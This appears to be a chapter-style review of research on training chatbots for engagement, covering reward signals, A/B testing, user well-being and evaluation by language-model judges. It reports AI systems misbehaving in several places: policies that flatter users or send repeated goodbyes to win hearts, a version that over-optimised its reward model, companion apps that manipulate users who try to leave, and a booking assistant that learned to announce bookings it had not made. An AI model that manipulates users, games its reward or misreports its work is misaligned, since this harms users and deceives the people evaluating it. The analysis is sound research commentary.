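Amazon's developers wanted short conversations that ended with the user launching a game. The policy in *Towards personalized dialog policies for conversational skill discovery* helps someone who says "let's play a game" choose among 1,903 games. At each turn it can offer a game, offer one, three or five categories, or answer a question about a game's rating. In training, it received +1 if the user launched a game and −1 if either side ended the dialogue without a launch. The discount factor γ of 0.9 favoured shorter conversations, because a launch four steps later was worth only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 as much. The reward had no separate penalty for length.

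The researchers trained the policy on a simulated user built from 180,000 real dialogues, then tested it against hand-written rules, with about 32,000 users in each group. The policy raised launches from 73.41% of dialogues to 76.99% and shortened the average dialogue from 4.97 turns to 4.65. The gain in launches is about ten times its standard error. The launch rate rose most among first-time users, from 72.68% to 77.14%. More launches and shorter dialogues both suit a person who asked for a game, but a launch counts as a success even if the user quits the game after ten seconds.

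*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, by Cohen, Ryu and colleagues at Google (2022), describes a policy that talks about animals in Google Assistant. Other programs propose facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and the policy chooses among them. A dozen evaluators had rated such choices from −3 to 7 in about 20,000 conversations, and training maximised the discounted sum of these ratings. Suitable sentences earned positive ratings, so a policy could raise its total by keeping a decent conversation going.

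The live test ran in December 2021 and January 2022, with eight trained policies and a control. The best policy lengthened conversations by 30% (the paper's text gives 32%). Explicit thanks and praise rose by 32%, and remarks such as "stop" or "shut up" fell by 18%. Users also turned down the assistant's suggestions 112% more often. Cohen and colleagues regard these refusals as an acceptable side effect of asking more questions, since a user who doesn't want to hear about cheetahs may be happy to pick another animal.

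That is plausible, but the rise in praise is weak support for it. If the figures are counts per conversation, praise per turn hardly changed (1.32/1.30 ≈ 1.02). The fall in complaints is better evidence, because a longer conversation gives users more chances to complain. Both kinds of remark were rare, and the researchers report no margins of error. Google deployed the policy.

Paid evaluators would have chosen a different model. They held 200 conversations with each of ten models and gave the eventual winner the lowest average score, 5.17. The model they rated highest, at 6.53, did worst with real users. Its conversations were slightly shorter than the control's and drew 27% more complaints. Cohen and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the wide spread of the ratings. But if the published spreads are standard deviations, the two models' average scores differ by about seven standard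 errors, which is far too much to be chance. The evaluators and the public evidently responded to different things. The researchers suggest that evaluators judge one reply at a time and keep talking after a conversation turns awkward, when a real user would leave.

In online shopping, a longer conversation may not help either side. Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy in the context*, of very large catalogues, describe an assistant that the company Gorgias runs for thousands of shops. Its policy decides whether to recommend a product or ask a question first. It takes the relevance scores s_i of the k = 50 best matches in the shop's catalogue and measures how evenly they are spread:

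$$P_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},\qquad B=\frac{-\sum_{i} P_i\log P_i}{\log k}$$

B is 0 when one product has the whole score and 1 when all 50 score the same. For the word "nails", B is high in a nail-supply shop and low in a general beauty shop that stocks only a few nail products. The assistant asks a question when B is above a threshold and recommends products when it is below.

Jarboui and Memari defined success as the average number of rounds per session. In a live test, the new policy produced longer conversations than the old one, as expected from a policy designed to ask clarifying questions. The share of conversations that led to a purchase rose slightly, but not significantly. They did not publish the figures or the number of shoppers, so the test may have been too small to detect a change. Their analysis of a million first messages suggests that most shoppers arrive with a clear product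 in mind. An extra question may only delay those shoppers, yet it would raise the success measure.

### Chai: longer conversations or more return visits

Long conversations are a more sensible aim when people talk for company. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a language model write four candidate replies at each turn, and a small reward model chose which to send. They trained reward models on two signs of approval: the user carried on talking, or did not press the button for a different reply. They then tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

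| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users asked to replace | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points either way, so the second and third reward models may be equally good at bringing people back. The reward model that produced the longest conversations was clearly worse at this than both.

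Chai normally ran a short test of about twelve hours, compared conversation lengths, and gave a 30-day test only to reward models that beat the previous best. Under this procedure, a reward model that added 3.6% to conversation length would not have received a 30-day test, although it raised return visits twice as much as the one that added 23.6%.

Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and delaying it by two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. A model that writes better but more slowly can therefore lose a live test.

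### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's researchers tried a signal that doesn't require the user to continue the conversation. Users of the Meta AI chatbot give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then ran a live test of three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

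Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% interval 0.7% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger (19% to 37%), though these intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The version with the larger weight sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The MIT policy that learned to ask a question in every turn had the opposite problem, because its reward favoured conversations that continued.

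The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and then 1.28. The researchers describe the larger drop as 16%, but the percentage means little because such scores have no natural zero. Under the usual model for training on preferences, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original's reply about 56% of the time. The loss on any one reply is modest, but it affects every user, while the extra hearts came on about three replies in ten thousand.

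The team also proposed using the heart predictor as a release test. They calculated the average predicted score of ten earlier models, none trained for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live tests, so a developer could block a model likely to get fewer hearts before release. Used alone, the test would have ranked the version with the repeated goodbyes first. The researchers would use it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

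Their evidence that hearts matter in the long run comes from comparing users. Those whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Contented people probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the chatbot does. Even if hearts caused the return visits, the effect here would be tiny. If the figure is the share of replies that received hearts, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The researchers do not publish return rates for the three versions.

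### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta development programme centred on engagement. The product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1. They developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight afterwards.

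For each new version, the team sampled recent conversations, and annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair. The team trained reward models to predict these choices, then trained the chat model on high-scoring replies and used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further. After offline checks, the team compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

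The tests used two measures, breadth and depth:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

n is the number of users in the group, and D is the number of periods in the test, presumably days. Y_{i,d} is 1 if user i was engaged in period d and 0 otherwise. S_i is the user's total engagement over the test (the appendix's example is messages sent), and A_i is 1 if that total is above zero. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at all.

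Suppose a group has three users. One chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 2, and the third never chats. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0)/3 = 38%, and depth is 72/2 = 36 messages. If a new model drives the second user away, breadth falls to 33% but depth nearly doubles, to 70, because the model can change the denominator of depth, as it can with CTR. A rise in depth is therefore good for the company only if breadth does not fall.

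The table gives the results for the eight deployed versions. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. "Internal" prompts came from conversations with staff and contractors, and "user" prompts came from the public.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
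| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions gained, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven versions did gain on each measure taken separately, but only six gained on both, and only four of those did so by more than the margin of error. The 8.8% and 19.4% gains came from different versions.

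Some of the improvement came from pictures and had little to do with conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9's entire gain. Version 10 began sending unrequested pictures, which the researchers call the main reason for its gain.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts, 70.7%, and the worst live result. Depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error, and breadth did not change. On internal prompts its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model usually scored the older version higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted. As in the over-optimisation curve, its scores had risen on the kind of conversation the reward model was best trained to judge, but it had not become more engaging.

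In response, the team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, tries to keep it below 65%, and treats a wide gap between user and internal prompts as a warning. A version can therefore fail by scoring too high, which is unusual for a completion condition. The reasoning is sound, because a policy that appears to win by a huge margin has probably moved beyond the replies that its reward model can judge.

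The evidence for the exact figure of 65% is weak. Version 11 had already exceeded it, at 66.5%, and was one of the most successful versions. Version 14, built after the team set the limit, reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth, although the researchers write that the later versions kept to the limit. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the one failure, version 12, more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version. But many different rules would fit a single failure.

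### Four biases in user signals

The main reward came from annotators' judgements, even though Meta had behavioural data from millions of users. The team also trained models to predict how users would respond to a reply, such as by continuing within ten minutes, reacting with a thumbs up or a heart, or writing a comment. In a small study, predictions of continuing and of thumbs up agreed well with the annotators' preferences, but the researchers found four biases that made the signals unsafe to use directly as a reward.

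Training on thumbs-up ratings biases a model toward long answers over clarifying questions, because users seldom give a thumbs up to the question but may give one to the answer that follows. It also biases the model toward flattery and farewells, much as training on hearts did, because people tend to press the button as they say thank you and good night.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the type of conversation, without assessing the reply's quality. Lastly, the models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who is already delighted may press thumbs up after a mediocre reply, and the model then rates the reply too highly because of the user's mood.

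Nie and colleagues kept the two better signals only to help rank several replies the system writes to the same message. The model then learns to imitate the best one. This limits how far training can change the model, because it imitates only the best of a few replies it could already write, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing it towards whatever the predictor scores highly.

Correcting the reward does not remove every bias. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans the training conversations as well.

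### What Meta did not measure

Besides engagement, the team tracked the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. The team also monitored needless refusals and preachy replies, and screened each version for safety. Engagement training made the model worse at some other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard Llama model of the same size, though few people use character chat for mathematics.

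The researchers list well-being among the purposes of the product, but they publish no measure of it. They did not report asking users whether they felt less lonely, slept worse, saw less of their friends or regretted the time they spent. Someone who sends twice as many messages may be enjoying the conversation or finding it hard to stop, and depth rises equally in both cases. The annotations don't measure well-being either, because the annotators' task was to choose the more engaging reply. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people tire of a character or come to depend on it.

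### The Bing fault

Search engineers had a similar problem more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a software fault gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant beside the bad results. Executives used Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the faulty version could have passed a release test based on these goals.

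To find a better test, Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

$$\text{queries}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The experiment fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, though a fall can also mean they gave up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. If a fault cut sessions per user by 5% and raised queries per session by 16%, total queries would rise by about 10% even though people were visiting less often.

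The same calculation applies to a chatbot, with turns in place of queries. Breadth in the CharacterFlywheel tests resembles sessions per user, while depth depends on both the number of sessions and their length.

### One criterion, agreed in advance

Kohavi and colleagues recommend that an organisation agree on an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure or weighted combination of measures that decides whether a version wins. Without one, a team with many measures can nearly always find some that improved. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of measures for each experiment but use only a handful to decide on release. Those few must respond within a short test and also indicate long-term business value and user satisfaction. Many of the rest serve as checks. For example, if a test should split users equally but one group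 is noticeably larger, something has gone wrong and the team should not trust the result.

The criterion has to include what the company might otherwise sacrifice. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their book on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a team judged on revenue alone could cover a website with adverts. Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. Choosing the weights is a value judgement that statistics can't settle. Chai's developers would have chosen one reward model if they had judged by conversation length and a different one if they had judged by return visits. A weighted sum of the two measures would only have made them state in advance how much each was worth.

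### Guardrails

A guardrail measure requires less of that weighing because it only has to stay above a limit. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Bing, 2013) describes a test of extra links inside adverts, which aimed to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. The links raised revenue, so a test of revenue alone would have approved them, but they harmed engagement, probably because they took up space on the page. The team kept the links and showed fewer adverts per search. The harm to engagement disappeared, and revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year.

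A guardrail also needs a margin, because a small test can miss harm. Version 8 of Meta's characters changed breadth by −0.4%, with a 95% interval from −1.7% to +1.0%. A rule that blocks only statistically significant falls would let this version through. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to stay above a set limit. With a limit of −1%, version 8 would fail, but version 15, with a lower end of −0.1%, would pass.

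The choice of guardrail matters as much as the margin. Bing used engagement measures as guardrails, which made sense as a counterweight to revenue. A chatbot judged mainly on engagement needs a different kind of guardrail, such as graded task success. Meta could have used the helpfulness score in its test of hearts as a guardrail, and a limit between 1.46 and 1.28 would have allowed the smaller weight and blocked the larger.

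### Holdout groups

A series of short tests can also overstate how much a product has improved. If every measured gain in the CharacterFlywheel series had been real and permanent, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But gains from novelty may fade, and the winner's curse inflates the best results. Nie and colleagues publish a rising curve of total engagement but acknowledge that the model updates do not account for all of the rise. New features, publicity and the seasons also affect how much people chat.

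A holdout group can separate these causes. The company leaves a random group of users on the old version for months while everyone else receives each update, then compares the two groups. Publicity and the seasons affect both groups alike, so the difference between them measures the updates' total effect. Kohavi reports in *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years* that Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of its experiments and changed the group once a year.

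Holdouts are burdensome for a chatbot company because it has to keep an outdated model running and withhold real improvements from the people in the group, though it can still give them urgent safety fixes. But they let the company observe slow effects that a seven-day test would miss. If the company also surveyed both groups, it could find out whether a year of engagement training had left people more satisfied or more dependent.

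### Short-term stand-ins

Teams that can't wait a year need a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one. Sessions per user is too insensitive for most tests. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi treats the effects of Bing's experiments on this measure as normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%. An apparent gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from zero, so Kohavi would look for a mistake before accepting it. Running the test for longer may not help. Kohavi and colleagues found that, for several of Bing's key measures, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not narrow as the weeks passed.

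To validate a short-term measure as a stand-in for a long-term one, a team can check across many past experiments whether the versions that raised the first also raised the second. Comparing users is not enough, since people who like a product will score well on both measures whatever the developers change. Meta's correlation of 0.95 across ten models is the right kind of evidence, but it shows only that predicted hearts forecast real hearts. The link from hearts to return visits rests on a comparison of users. Chai's experiment compared versions on both measures, and all three reward models raised conversation length and return visits above the baseline. Length was therefore a fair guide to whether a reward model helped at all, but not to which one helped most.

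A stand-in for return visits can also stop predicting them once developers train on it, so the team has to check the prediction again with versions trained that way. Even a reliable prediction is only as useful as return visits are for measuring satisfaction. Kohavi and colleagues could reasonably assume that people came back to Bing because it had served them well, since a dissatisfied searcher can easily switch to a competitor. Someone who returns every night to the same AI character may be satisfied, lonely or driven by habit, and the visit looks the same in the logs.

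## Observations and surveys of users

Logs don't record why a person clicked or came back, so researchers have to compare them with other evidence, such as human judgements of quality or users' own accounts. Some search engine features allow this comparison because they have both click records and quality labels. For some vague searches, Microsoft's Bing displays a clarification pane, which contains a question such as "What version of Windows are you looking for?" and a row of up to five short answers. Clicking an answer starts a more specific search.

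### Position and size

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) examined 74.6 million showings of this pane. To test for position bias, the researchers compared pairs of panes that were identical except that two neighbouring answers had swapped places. In panes with two or three answers, an answer got more clicks in the left-hand place 56% to 58% of the time, where 50% would mean position made no difference. In panes with four or five answers, the figure ranged from 47% to 58%, and the first place did no better than the second. The effect is modest, probably because people can read a row of short answers at a glance.

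The size of an answer mattered more, at least in short rows. Longer answers took up more room and attracted more clicks. For panes with two answers, a model that accounted for size and position closed about 70% of the gap between a model that assumed no bias and the best possible prediction, but for panes with five answers it closed only about 4%. A policy trained on clicks could therefore raise its CTR in short rows by producing longer answers, much as Baidu's click predictor came to favour longer suggestions.

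### Clicks and quality labels

*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) contains three datasets from the same feature. The first records clicks on panes for 414,362 searches, of which only 71,188 received any clicks. The second covers 64,007 searches for which Bing had shown different panes to different users. For the third, at least three trained annotators judged each of 2,832 panes. They rated the question, the set of answers and the results page behind each answer as good (2), fair (1) or bad (0). The click data record engagement on a scale from 0 (no clicks) to 10.

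The table compares average engagement in the first set with the annotators' average ratings in the third.

| Words in the search | Engagement (0–10) | Question quality (0–2) | Answer quality (0–2) | Results page quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.97 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.78 |

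As searches got longer, people clicked more, but annotators rated the questions and results pages lower. Their ratings of the answers hardly changed. The researchers concluded that engagement does not necessarily reflect quality. They still recommended that developers with access to real users run live tests with measures such as CTR, and suggested trained annotators as the alternative.

The comparison is limited because long and short searches come from people in different situations. Long searches are often full questions, and in the study of 74.6 million showings, searches phrased as questions drew 64% more clicks on the pane than others. People who type whole questions may be more willing to click. Developers therefore shouldn't use clicks to compare panes for different kinds of search, but the figures don't show that people prefer the worse of two panes for the same search. Testing that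 would require both clicks and labels for several panes per search, and the second MIMICS set has only the clicks.

Lotze, Klut and colleagues (2021) later used the data in *Ranking Clarifying Questions Based on Predicted User Engagement*. They treated predicted clicks as a sign of relevance and found that adding them improved the ranking of panes. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) lists another dataset, MIMICS-Duo, designed for evaluating panes offline and online.

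The click study itself provides better evidence that clicks can improve quality. Zamani and colleagues compared several models for choosing among panes. Their own model, which learned mainly from clicks with some fine-tuning on human labels, raised engagement by 92% over an earlier method, and the share of results pages that annotators rated good rose from 75% to 82%. A simpler model raised engagement by 67% but left the share of good pages at 75%. A third raised engagement by 26%, while the share of good pages fell to 72%. All three reduced the share of bad pages. The labelled test covered only 122 searches, so small differences mean little, but the rise in clicks clearly predicted poorly how much the share of good pages would increase.

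### Good abandonment

A person who searches for the height of a mountain may find the figure at the top of the results page and leave without clicking anything. Search researchers call this good abandonment. It also happens when a chatbot answers a question fully and the user ignores the suggested follow-ups. A test based on clicks counts these users the same as those who gave up, so it penalises a policy for answering well.

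In Bing's data, panes for ambiguous searches, which could refer to several different things, got less than half as many clicks as panes for searches with one subject but several aspects. Good abandonment may explain the difference. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top results often already covered the most likely meaning of an ambiguous search, so people skipped the pane.

Since a page can satisfy people without a click, the researchers counted signs of dissatisfaction instead: clicks on a result that the user soon abandoned, and similar searches within a short time, such as five minutes. Sessions in which people used the pane had 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing's sessions overall. The comparison is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because Bing doesn't show the pane for many searches. People also chose whether to use it, and someone who gives up without clicking or searching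 again leaves no sign of dissatisfaction.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

Chat assistants are harder to judge because many people use them for advice or company, and there may be no results page to grade. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT use relates to users' well-being.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, received survey replies from 2,333 randomly selected users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 1,743 heavy users, who had ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find changes in its voice or personality distressing. The questions were mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the survey can't show whether heavy users were better at getting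 what they wanted.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the trial in which the worse outcomes appeared. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. They averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

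People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and reported more compulsive or harmful use, even after adjusting for their earlier scores on each measure. Socialising fell and dependence rose most clearly in the groups with the highest use. Across the whole sample, however, the link was weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

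The trial can't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more. Adjusting for starting scores helps with such differences, but it can't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised less. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), the two teams' joint summary, also describes the links with heavy use as correlations, not causes.

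The randomly assigned voices provide a better test of whether a more engaging design does harm. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people given text. That 42% increase would easily pass a release test based on time spent. The joint summary reports no worse outcomes for them than for people given text or the neutral voice. Less than two extra minutes a day for four weeks may be too little to do measurable harm, but the result is evidence against treating every rise in engagement as a warning.

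As in the simulated therapy conversations, a small group of people at risk can be missed in averages. Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. Most heavy users rarely showed any given sign of it, but a few showed signs in more than half of their conversations.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer characters for friendship, romance or support, and many earn money from adverts and subscriptions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave, using an audit of existing apps and separate experiments on people.

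For the audit, GPT-4o played a user of six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract describes these as "real farewells". Two of the researchers classified the replies, looking for tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, or describing the character as physically holding the user back.

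| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. The audit can't establish why the others differed. Their developers may have trained them for longer conversations, or the cause may be how the characters were written, since a jealous lover might beg the user to stay. Chai, whose developers had trained chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five.

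In one of the experiments, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. After four other tactics, including guilt and physical restraint, they averaged between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

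Participants rated their feelings about Jessie's reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, and curiosity accounted for them after the hint, but enjoyment did not account for them. These ratings are weaker evidence than the message counts, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. However, what people wrote also supports the conclusion that they weren't staying for enjoyment. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters included another clear statement that the person wanted to leave, and some people wrote things like "Sorry that's a little creepy". A developer who measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these.

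The effect could be large enough to decide a release test. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. If the hint worked as well in a real app as in the experiment, it would add 0.4 to 0.8 messages to the average conversation. For comparison, XiaoIce's module for changing the subject added half a turn. The real effect could be smaller, because paid participants who send a goodbye on instruction may be easier to delay than users who need to leave.

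In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages increased these reactions the most. A tactic that scores well on conversation length might therefore score badly on return visits, although people don't always leave an app when they say they will.

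### Why people come back

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They interviewed all 18, collected four weeks of diaries from eight, and held two focus groups with seven. Many participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They valued a listener who was available at any hour, didn't judge them and cost far less than therapy. One couldn't afford $200 for a session, and another didn't want to wear out friends by complaining.

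The same people described problems that wouldn't show up in a count of visits. One said a chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Others wrote instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, and one found that its constant questions made a spiral of worry worse. They kept using chatbots because the alternatives were too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing. Vecchione and colleagues therefore argue that continued use isn't evidence of trust or acceptance. Their sample is small and self-selected, so it can show that some people return for these reasons, but not how many.

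There is still a good case for taking return visits seriously. A person who comes back every evening knows much better than a developer reading the logs how the last conversation went, what other help is available and what it costs. If a company treated these visits as a symptom and made its chatbot less available, it could take away help that people valued without making therapy any cheaper.

That argument is stronger for keeping a chatbot available than for choosing between two versions of it. In an A/B test, therapy costs the same for both groups, so a difference in return visits comes from the chatbots. The version with more visits may give better help, or it may be harder to stop using. Finding out which requires information about what happened to people afterwards.

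*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for a change in how companies train chatbots. It proposes that companies offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users who opted in would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. With their permission, the company would ask them days or weeks later about regret, progress towards their goals or satisfaction with life. It would use the answers first to evaluate the mode and later, if they proved reliable, to train it.

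One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. Raters who judge one reply at a time would never mark it down for this. Developers could instead score replies for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, or compare whole conversations by their later results, which is the most direct and most expensive option.

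The main objection is paternalism, because a company that trains a chatbot for users' own good has to decide what that good is and may be wrong about a particular person. Someone who asks for comfort after a funeral may not want coaching. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels would still influence people.

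Asking users later also makes the proposal less paternalistic than it first appears, because they still make the judgement themselves. But it doesn't settle which of their judgements should count. A person might choose to be challenged in the morning and switch the mode off at midnight, when the challenge would matter most. Letting them switch it off respects their choice but limits how much the mode can help. Follow-ups require people to share sensitive information about their lives, so the company would need to collect as little as possible.

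### Measuring success directly

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they achieved their goals, but the timing matters. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the difference between the two chatbots appeared only after people had learned whether their purchase was suitable.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Suppose a chatbot solves the problem for 75% of its users, and 10% of those users answer a survey, compared with 5% of the rest. The measured success rate will be 86%. A delayed survey loses even more people. The ChatGPT trial paid participants $100 to complete it, but 61% of recruits didn't finish.

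A language model can judge every conversation without relying on users to respond, but it also makes errors. In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers had a model check each message for signs of emotional involvement, and counted a conversation if any message showed the sign. They note that this produces more false alarms in long conversations. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 39% of those with fifty. Counting a conversation as successful whenever any reply seemed to solve the problem would have the same fault, and would again favor the policy with the longest conversations.

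Models can also be too generous, as the simulated airline and retail customers were when they rated the service. A developer can correct for a generous judge by having people check a sample of its verdicts. If p is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge recognises and b is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes, the measured rate is

$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

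The two help-desk policies in the earlier example have true success rates of 75% for A and 60% for B. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 for both, the judge scores them at 72.5% and 62%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, so the developer needs about 320 conversations per policy instead of 150 to detect it.

The ranking fails if one policy is better at making failures look like successes. If the judge accepted more than 46% of B's failures, it would score B above A. Training could easily produce such a policy. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the booking assistant learned to announce bookings it hadn't made. The developer therefore has to measure a and b separately for each policy, and again after further training.

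The people who check the judge will sometimes disagree with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the annotators in the two Bing studies scored 0.63 and 0.72 when they rated panes and results pages. In the audit of companion apps, the two researchers had the narrower task of deciding whether a reply to a goodbye was manipulative, and they scored at least 0.91 on a related scale. Graders would probably agree more often about whether a customer received a refund than about whether a conversation was helpful, but many people who talk to a chatbot have no goal that definite.

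## The GPT-4o release of April 2025 and its aftermath

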